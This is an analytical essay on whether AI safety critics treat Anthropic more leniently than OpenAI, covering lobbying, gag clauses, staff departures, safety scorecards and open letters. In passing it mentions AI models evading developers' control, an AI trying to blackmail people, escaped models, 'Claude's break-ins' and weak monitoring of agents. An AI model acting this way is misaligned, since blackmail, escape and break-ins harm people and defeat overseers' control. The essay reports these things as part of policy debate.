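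His evidence is mostly private. He said that people representing Anthropic had argued against making safety frameworks compulsory, but that he couldn't describe the meeting without exposing his source. An employee of one of the AI companies offered a more innocent interpretation, that someone could support requiring every company to have some safety framework but oppose writing the detailed rules of 2023 into law. People who weren't at the meeting can't tell which of these the lobbyists opposed, because they don't know what the lobbyists said.

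Some public evidence supports Samin's view. In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, a commenter recalled Senator Cory Booker asking Clark an open question about policy. Clark answered that his priority was getting the government to use AI successfully. He said powerful systems might need tests for national-security risks, but that the country could otherwise "mostly rely on existing regulations". The greatest risk he named was that America wouldn't use the technology. The commenter concluded that Clark either didn't care much about misaligned AI or wasn't being open with policymakers. Mowshowitz saw a similar gap in Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House.

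But Clark hasn't always avoided the subject. In June 2025 he told a House committee that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. These remarks show that Anthropic's emphasis varies with its audience, but because they were all public, they can't establish what its lobbyists say in private.

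The leaked draft is better evidence, because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers and didn't expect the public to read it. It doesn't support the strongest version of Samin's claim, since it lists a model evading its developer's control as one of three grounds for a blocking order, and also covers containment failures and AI research done by AI. A lobbyist who wanted to keep Congress from thinking about loss of control wouldn't have put it in the bill. But the draft does support his broader suspicion that Anthropic asks for less in private than its public statements suggest. It left out Amodei's proposals for slowing frontier AI development, which Cimino said were too new for the company to have worked out how to turn them into law.

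A fair test would also need OpenAI's private drafts, and none has leaked. Someone gave Anthropic's draft to Politico, and it would be odd if that alone made Anthropic look worse. Samin said the two companies' lobbyists sound alike, which would be a reason to criticise both equally.

### Did the good bills provide cover for the others?

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of pro-safety decisions that had involved sacrifices, starting with Anthropic's support for SB 53. He said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company. Mowshowitz accepted that such steps had involved sacrifices, but still found the draft unacceptable.

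Anthropic is more likely to have been shielded from criticism over the RAISE Act. In June 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the bill, Clark said Anthropic was still concerned that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the fines might hurt smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill applied only to developers spending enormous sums on computing. Samin accused Anthropic of misrepresenting it and told employees who worked on making its models more capable to stop. Yet the episode never became as big a scandal as OpenAI's subpoenas or Anthropic's later draft, and three months afterwards Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which gave people a more flattering example of its politics. Both companies welcomed the revised RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it that December.

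OpenAI's letter to Newsom about SB 53 is a fairer comparison than the subpoenas, since publicly criticising a bill is a normal part of lawmaking. The letter also sought to weaken a state law while professing support for regulation, and it too got modest attention until Calvin was served a subpoena at dinner. In both cases the community reacted mildly to a company's technical objections and much more strongly to something easy to understand.

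If Anthropic's reputation protected it from criticism, it probably did so before the draft leaked. The company had been promoting the framework behind the draft since June, and its offer to let governments block dangerous models made an appealing headline. Few people publicly asked how high the bar for blocking would be, or how much state law Anthropic would trade for it. They might have asked sooner if OpenAI had made the same offer. But frameworks usually leave such questions open, and critics were also busy all summer following incidents of escaped models. Once critics had the wording, they got Anthropic to promise a rewrite in about three days.

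## Were gag clauses and disputes with staff judged alike?

Leaks revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had both got departing employees to promise not to criticise them, in what are called non-disparagement agreements. Both companies had used versions that forbade people to mention the agreement itself, so outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for contentment. OpenAI's agreements became public in May 2024 and Anthropic's in July.

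### OpenAI's exit papers

Kelsey Piper of Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she described an exit agreement that barred former OpenAI employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

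Signing was risky too, because people who signed became liable for any damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke the terms, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from soon afterwards. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, and it lists former OpenAI staff who had since taken senior jobs at evaluators and government institutes. It invited former employees who were free of the agreement to say so, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous. One commenter had been slow to speak up because OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticising it but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so the commenter had asked permission first.

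Altman apologised within a day. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Days later, Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, since he and other executives had signed papers that put people's equity at risk. The blogger Hasnain reproduced Vox's account of one of these documents, a letter signed by Jason Kwon that gave people 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain" their equity. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

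OpenAI backed down on 23 May. CNBC (2024) reported that the company told former employees it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and promised to release them from the non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered most past employees.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

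Citing private information, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity but thought the effect on public debate was "similarly bad".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to see that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

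At least one agreement had been clear. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, had explicitly promised to keep the agreement's existence secret. Habryka said McCandlish's statement looked to him like "a straightforward lie", but Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the secrecy clause. Anthropic then said it was telling people they could now talk about their confidential agreements, not denying that it had used them.

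Nanda published the wording. The ban on disparagement bound both him and Anthropic, and it allowed him to report crimes and regulatory breaches and to make disclosures protected by British employment law. Anthropic had given him a cash payment and paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes. In 2024 he asked the company to release him from both promises, and it did.

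| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the terms | Departing employees, as standard; more than 500 may have signed | People offered severance agreements, and some staff outside the US; number unknown |
| Cost of refusing | Possible loss of equity already earned | In Nanda's case, loss of a cash payment |
| Secrecy | Signers couldn't mention the agreement | The same, in the agreements that Nanda and Habryka described |
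| Correction | Wrote to former employees six days after the first report | Began removing the terms two weeks after the report on OpenAI, but announced this only when challenged |
| Release | Promised to most former employees, but not where the ban was mutual | Allowed everyone to reveal their agreement and raise safety concerns; Nanda got a full release by asking |

OpenAI's correction was better in one way, because OpenAI wrote to its former employees, while Anthropic left its own to find a forum comment and email the company. But OpenAI's promise to release people would not have covered an agreement like Nanda's, which bound both sides.

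### Did the milder terms justify the milder reaction?

OpenAI faced the bigger scandal, which national news outlets covered for days. In June, a group of current and former employees published a letter calling for more freedom to speak. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific allegations thin, but noted their explanation that agreements they had signed stopped them from saying more. Mowshowitz advised people against working at OpenAI, even on safety. Altman was still facing criticism over the affair in April 2025, when Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told a court that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of the company's practices, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov worked for a competitor, but the leaked papers gave people other reasons to doubt Altman's account.

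The argument about Anthropic seems to have stayed mostly on LessWrong, where some of the criticism was sharp. Besides the accusation of lying, one commenter said that Anthropic should have come forward when the OpenAI story broke, not after Habryka had built up pressure. Samin later included the episode in his wider case against Anthropic's governance. Others defended the company. A commenter who had founded a startup said that severance templates from an investor and a law firm both contained the same two clauses. The commenter also warned against equating the two cases, since much less money was at stake at Anthropic.

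That commenter was right about the money, because threatening to take millions of dollars people have already earned is far more coercive than offering them extra pay they can turn down. OpenAI also appears to have applied its terms much more widely, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people signed there. These differences justify much harsher criticism of OpenAI.

They don't excuse the secrecy, which was similar at both companies and caused much of the harm. Nanda said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and had recommended that several friends take safety jobs there. If he gave any of that advice before he was released from his promise not to disparage the company, those friends couldn't have known about the promise. They deserved to know, though nothing suggests he would have advised them differently without it.

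Timing helped Anthropic. By the time its agreements came to light, it could say that it was already removing the terms, and readers could compare it with OpenAI, whose example was much worse. Had Anthropic's agreements come out first, the news that an AI safety company had secretly paid people not to criticise it would probably have been a bigger story. But because of the OpenAI scandal, people also knew what to look for. Someone had already opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic routinely did the same, and soon after OpenAI backed down, Mowshowitz passed on an employment lawyer's view that it would be surprising if Anthropic didn't. Critics could have pressed Anthropic for an answer then. Their slowness might be a sign of leniency, but they were also busy with OpenAI, and they had documents about OpenAI but only a lawyer's guess about Anthropic.

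The agreements also distort counts of criticism. If hundreds of former OpenAI employees believed they couldn't speak, the public heard too little criticism of OpenAI before May 2024, and some of the later surge may have been a backlog. This effect is easy to exaggerate, though. A former OpenAI employee who had signed and later worked at METR wrote in a comment on the list of names that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality rules, the companies' informal power over researchers, and researchers' wish to seem neutral did more to discourage criticism. Anthropic has the same kinds of power, and a company can keep that power after dropping its non-disparagement terms.

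### "Gambling with our lives"

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted American companies to agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

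Senior Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

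The company's statement was more defensive. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and wanted a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases. This partly met Coxon's request for coordination but didn't address his charge that Anthropic shouldn't be in the race.

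Coxon blamed both companies, but Anthropic got most of the headlines because he had just left it. Politicians mostly treated his warning as a reason to regulate all AI companies. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and that the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty. Some people suspected the warning was a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued convincingly against this, because no bank preparing a share sale wants the client's head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan. The suspicion had some basis, though, since the article accepted that talk of doom had been good for Anthropic's business.

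### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The early reports said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an unnamed outside safety organisation.

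The researchers gave their side about a week later, in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him any more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

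OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company didn't say what information the three had shared or which rule each had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something he wasn't allowed to send. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more strictly than usual because it disliked what METR was learning. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

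### What can the two disputes show?

Coxon's resignation is hard to compare with OpenAI's dismissals. Coxon chose to leave, and Anthropic isn't accused of mistreating him, so people could judge his argument from what they already knew about the companies. To judge the dismissals, they need facts about OpenAI's conduct that only the people involved have. Coxon had also accused OpenAI, and a critic could agree with everything he wrote about Anthropic and still be angrier at OpenAI in October, because firing someone for safety work, if that is what happened, is a more specific wrong than taking part in a race.

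Jan Leike is a closer match for Coxon. He helped lead OpenAI's team on long-term risks and resigned in May 2024, in the same week as the Vox report, writing that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's, which would give Leike about 6 million. Anthropic's former employee (Coxon) drew the larger audience even though Leike was much more senior. But most of these readers weren't in the safety community, and Coxon was writing about two companies, after a summer of hacking incidents and just before both planned to sell shares. The attention explanation accounts for the difference well, and the view counts are little evidence of whether safety advocates were fair.

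The companies' answers to their departing critics were also more alike than the events of autumn 2026 suggest. Altman said in 2024 that he was sad to see Leike go and that OpenAI had more work to do, a milder version of what Amodei said about Coxon. It was easy for both chief executives to be gracious to someone who had left voluntarily and whose complaint was about the company's general direction. OpenAI was much more guarded about the three researchers, but it was defending its decision to fire them, and a fuller explanation might have revealed the information it said it was protecting. Critics who think better of Anthropic because Amodei agreed with Coxon are therefore comparing his reply to a resignation with OpenAI's defence of a dismissal.

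## What do ratings, open letters and forum threads show overall?

Scorecards are steadier than reactions to a single scandal, which depend partly on what else happened that week, because the people who compile them ask the same questions about both companies at the same time. Anthropic has come first in every edition of the best-known scorecard. Yet in November 2026 the leaders of the group that publishes it signed a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

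### Three scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark chairs, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Some of the evidence came from a survey that Anthropic and OpenAI both answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using a fixed standard and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

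SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 percent on one it covers moderately, and 100 percent on one where it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

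Zach Stein-Perlman, who sent Anthropic his list of requests in 2024, runs the third scorecard, AI Lab Watch. He looked at a wider range of work to prevent catastrophes, including safety research, and last updated the site in September 2025.

The Future of Life Institute first graded AI companies in 2024, when Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Tegmark said then that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The July and December 2025 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index* show OpenAI catching up somewhat.

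| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | C | D+ or lower |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 34% | 33% |

Both companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions of the index. OpenAI's fell by only 0.03 points, but that lowered its grade from C+ to C, although its grade still appears as C+ in one sentence of the 2026 index.

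SaferAI's one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving a company from 25 to 50 percent on three of them would add more than a point to its total, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about such scores. They rated OpenAI higher for identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic higher for treating risks and for governance. SaferAI had also given Anthropic a lower score in 2025 than in its first assessment in October 2024, so it hasn't simply favoured the company. The December paper covers the RSP as it stood in May 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. SaferAI's method penalises vague wording, so version 3.0 would probably lose points for that.

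What a scorecard counts can change its results a lot. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The institute's own reviewers did its grading, but it also borrowed SaferAI's indicators for judging safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. If all three scorecards favour the same company, that is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate investigations did.

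### Do the ratings reward paperwork?

Anthropic publishes more about its safety work than most companies, so a scorecard based on documents could favour it even if the graders don't. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them.

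The institute's July 2026 grades allow a rough check, because some areas depend on published documents more than others.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | 1.0 |
| Current harms | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | 0.6 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | 0.4 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | 0 |

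Based on these rounded grades, Anthropic leads by an average of 0.45 points. If we leave out the information sharing category, the lead is still 0.42. If we also leave out governance and safety frameworks, where reviewers rely heavily on written policies, it falls to 0.23. So documents might account for about half of Anthropic's lead. That may be an overestimate, because reviewers also marked OpenAI down on governance for a whistleblowing record that didn't match its policy.

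The rest of the lead comes from the current harms category, which covers models' safety test results, reported incidents and military work. OpenAI lost credit there over lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. But ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so OpenAI would probably face more such lawsuits even if the two products were equally safe.

SaferAI also made a choice that helped Anthropic. It graded the RSP rather than the Frontier Compliance Framework because the RSP was more comprehensive. That is a sensible way to find out how much Anthropic has promised. But Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, while SaferAI graded OpenAI on the same framework that The Midas Project accused it of illegally breaching.

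The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a C in July 2025 and a B- a year later, although Anthropic had dropped its central promise in between. OpenAI's grade rose too, from C to C+. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the first recommendation to the company is to reverse it. But the reviewers also found Anthropic's new policy the most detailed of any company's. They could credit a company for identifying risks, setting thresholds and assigning responsibility, so one broken promise, however important, was only part of the grade.

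A scorecard can avoid this problem by testing models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. A company can't raise its score by writing a longer policy, but the results don't show whether it keeps its promises or what it tells legislators.

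### Were the graders fair?

The July index seems hard on Anthropic in one passage and soft in another. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, but that reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. The reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school, but credited its refusal to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some extra criticism was reasonable because Anthropic had started military work early and faced a specific allegation, but the other companies' reversals deserved some attention too.

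The softer passage says that leaders' reassuring public statements did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic. The reviewers knew by then that Anthropic had abandoned its pause commitment, but they did not know about its draft bill to override state laws, which leaked in October. One could also argue that Amodei's statements about AI are rarely reassuring.

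The reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade, a D+, for existential safety, which covers the danger that matters most to the safety community. Several described both companies as racing towards AI that improves itself and "risking an irreversible loss of control".

The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But they included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed less than a year earlier, and David Krueger, who later signed the November statement against Anthropic. Neither fact shows that their grades were unfair, and the two would presumably lean in different directions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't compare how each reviewer judged the two companies.

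The institute's staff also finished collecting evidence just before the summer, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face hack, Claude's break-ins or the gap in Anthropic's biological filters. The next edition will show whether these lower the two companies' grades by similar amounts.

METR knows more about both companies than most graders do because it has worked with their unpublished material. In May it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. In October it reviewed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. A heading by Mowshowitz summarised that review as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right mainly because its models weren't capable enough yet, so the review was hardly an endorsement of the company's safeguards.

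At OpenAI, METR helped investigate the Hugging Face hack and separately found weaknesses in how the company monitored its own AI agents. So METR was critical of both companies, but its verdicts can't be compared directly because it judged the quality of Anthropic's argument about risk and examined an accident and a safeguard at OpenAI. The verdicts don't suggest that METR has been protecting either company.

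### Campaigns against each company

OpenAI faced large organised campaigns earlier. In April 2025 former employees, academics and others wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to ensure that the nonprofit kept control of the company when it restructured. That June, two watchdogs, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and culture. Protesters have also demonstrated outside OpenAI's offices.

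For some years, Anthropic received less public criticism than OpenAI. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes" from departing researchers, and that most public criticism had been aimed at OpenAI. This is a journalist's impression rather than a count, and it doesn't show why Anthropic was criticized less. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about or been less willing to complain.

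The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the largest campaign against Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came on 18 November, the day before the company's shares were due to start trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company uses its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public, despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that people must reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

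*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a coalition of people who rarely agree about AI, including safety researchers, ethicists, supporters of open-source models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and several mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) covers the appeal and includes a photograph of protest messages outside Anthropic's headquarters.

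Many of these people don't belong to the safety community, and some oppose its aims. But the signers also include Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, and Mikhail Samin. It is hard to argue that the community as a whole protects Anthropic when so many leaders of its organisations signed.

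Several signers, though, lead groups that want to pause AI development and were never likely to approve of a company pursuing it, so their signatures don't show that Anthropic's supporters have turned against it. One of them, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, explains in *Anthropic delenda est* why she singles out Anthropic, which she calls perhaps not the most evil AI company but "the most insidious". She argues that it does the same harm as every other company building superintelligence, and adds to that harm by persuading people that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

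*The MisAnthropic Statement* gives a similar reason. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Here the critics themselves give the higher-bar explanation. It is a legitimate reason to write about Anthropic's branding, since a company that sells itself as safe invites people to check, but a weaker reason to condemn only Anthropic for racing, because OpenAI is racing too.

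One of the accusations, that Anthropic weakened its pledges quietly, is unfair as worded. Constantin reports that the weakening cited in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which accompanied the statement, was the removal of the pause commitment in February. Anthropic announced that change, and its staff spent weeks defending it in public. Anthropic did weaken some other pledges quietly in 2025, such as its security standard.

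Johnston's record is the most useful here because his group has led campaigns against both companies. It helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, and criticised Anthropic's compliance framework. Johnston then signed the statement against Anthropic. He devoted more work to OpenAI, but he was willing to judge either company harshly overall.

The Future of Life Institute's leaders can also sign a statement against the company that tops their index without contradicting themselves, because a C+ is a poor grade and the index was never meant to certify anyone as safe. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Anthropic's share sale gave critics an obvious occasion to call the company insufficient. If OpenAI sells shares too, it will be worth seeing whether the same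 people organise anything comparable.

### "A miasma of distrust"

Critics can also face a double standard if people demand more evidence for accusations against one company than against the other. The best-documented argument about this followed Samin's long LessWrong post of November 2025, "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy". Samin criticised the company's broken assurances, secret severance terms and oversight. According to the summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, he considered its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence. He asked Anthropic's staff to consider stopping work on AI capabilities or pressing for stronger governance.

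Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that Samin had collected evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should put it in one place. But he thought the post was written to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to understand the company. He asked what standard Samin was applying, and whether "untrustworthy" meant compared with other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. He also asked how far Anthropic's reversals showed deception rather than its leaders changing their minds.

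Samin asked which parts were unfair. Ngo listed several sentences in which he couldn't tell evidence from inference, such as the claim that Anthropic was now basically just as focused as OpenAI on selling products. He said that might be true, but he would want to know how each company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time. He would have preferred a few well-supported accusations. He thought criticism like Samin's mostly created "a miasma of distrust" between Anthropic and LessWrong without establishing which standards the company had broken.

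Some of this was a reasonable request for precision. But outsiders can't find out how Anthropic's executives divide their time, so a critic required to prove that would have to drop the claim. Ngo recognised that his standard made criticism harder, and he sympathised with Samin's frustration that people seemed to trust Anthropic naively. Another commenter liked most that the post stuck to facts. They pointed out that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, so readers could judge whether to rely on its promises without guessing at anyone's intentions. Part of the thread was about Samin himself, including his nationality and his other posts, and he repeatedly asked people to return to the facts.

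Ngo had little personal reason to protect Anthropic, since about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He had also made the same demand earlier, when Samin criticised Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company funded by OpenAI. Ngo complained that Samin hadn't spelled out how the company's work could cause a disaster or what he wanted done instead. This is some evidence that Ngo's standard didn't depend on the company, but it is limited because he was a friend of Red Queen Bio's founders and his shares gave him a stake in OpenAI's reputation.

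An OpenAI employee in the discussion rejected the idea that either company was untrustworthy, but said the comments weren't the right place to argue about it and that OpenAI "has no shortage of critical press". Someone then asked whether any OpenAI leader had ever faced sustained, serious questioning about the company's reasons for opposing AI regulation. Extensive critical coverage doesn't show that any leader has.

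The employee still had a point about where the arguments happen. Much of the detailed criticism of OpenAI appears in newspapers, where editors and lawyers check the evidence before publication. Criticism of Anthropic more often appears on forums, where readers, including Anthropic's staff, check it in public afterwards. Anthropic's critics may therefore feel that they face more demands for proof, even though OpenAI's critics also faced such demands in private. One EA Forum writer justified a deliberately one-sided case against Anthropic by arguing that its employees already made good arguments for the company there.

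There are also signs that people have given Anthropic more benefit of the doubt. In an early discussion of the two safety frameworks, one commenter preferred Anthropic's first RSP to OpenAI's framework, while accepting that the RSP made few hard commitments and lacked the crucial tests for ASL-4. This was partly because Anthropic had acknowledged the gap and might fill it well in the next version, whereas OpenAI's framework seemed "doomed". The preference also had a solid basis, because the RSP covered models used inside the company and OpenAI's framework had almost no protections for internal use. But the hope that Anthropic would fill the gap was misplaced, because it later withdrew its promise to define the next safety level in advance.

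These examples don't settle whether OpenAI's critics are treated less harshly than Anthropic's. *The OpenAI Files* would make a good comparison with Samin's post, since both gathered many complaints into a general case against a company's leadership. A researcher could check what share of the replies to each asked for more evidence, questioned the author's motives or complained about tone.

### A count that someone could do

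Nobody appears to have published a count of forum posts, votes and tone by company. It would take fairly little work, because LessWrong and the EA Forum keep most of their old discussions and vote totals online. A researcher would first pair similar acts by the two companies, such as their competitor clauses and their hacking incidents, and then collect every comment on them from people who had discussed both acts in a pair.

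Assistants would replace the names of companies, products and executives with neutral labels. Other people would rate how harsh each comment was, whether the commenter gave the company the benefit of the doubt, and what action the commenter wanted. Some raters would still recognise the events, so all raters should also guess which company each comment was about. If the results differed between comments whose company the raters identified and comments whose company they didn't, the raters' own opinions might be affecting the scores.

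Suppose 60 people had commented on both companies, and 36 were harsher on OpenAI while 24 were harsher on Anthropic. This would be weak evidence of leniency towards Anthropic, because if each person were equally likely to be harsher on either company, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 16 percent of the time. The split would have to reach 39 to 21 to meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A sample of a few dozen prominent critics could therefore fail to reveal a modest bias, which is a good reason to include ordinary commenters.

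The researcher should analyse votes separately. For each author who has criticised both companies, the researcher could compare the votes on their posts about each, allowing for length and date. If the same writers regularly got more votes for criticising OpenAI than for criticising Anthropic, the bias might lie with readers. The researcher would still need blind ratings of severity, in case OpenAI's acts were worse.

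## Do money and personal ties make critics lenient?

People who suspect favouritism towards Anthropic usually blame money and friendship. Those ties exist, and the share sale of November 2026 made some of them worth billions of dollars. But safety funders were once closely tied to OpenAI too. Ties only give critics a motive for leniency. There is much less evidence about whether critics act on that motive, and even a careful count of their comments wouldn't show why they went easier on one company.

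### Investors who pay for safety work

Two of Anthropic's first investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also among the biggest donors to AI safety. They took part in a $124 million funding round in 2021 that valued the company at about $550 million before the investment. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Later investors diluted the early stakes, but the gain was still enormous.

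Tallinn gave away roughly $51 million in 2024, mostly for AI safety. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), a repost of a New York Times article, calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He also sat in on Anthropic's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

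In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. This removes the most obvious motive for leniency, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it funds groups that judge the company.

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares after Anthropic's first funding round. That tie ended in 2024, when FTX's stake sold for $884 million, according to Fortune (2025), and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers.

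### Tallinn's reply

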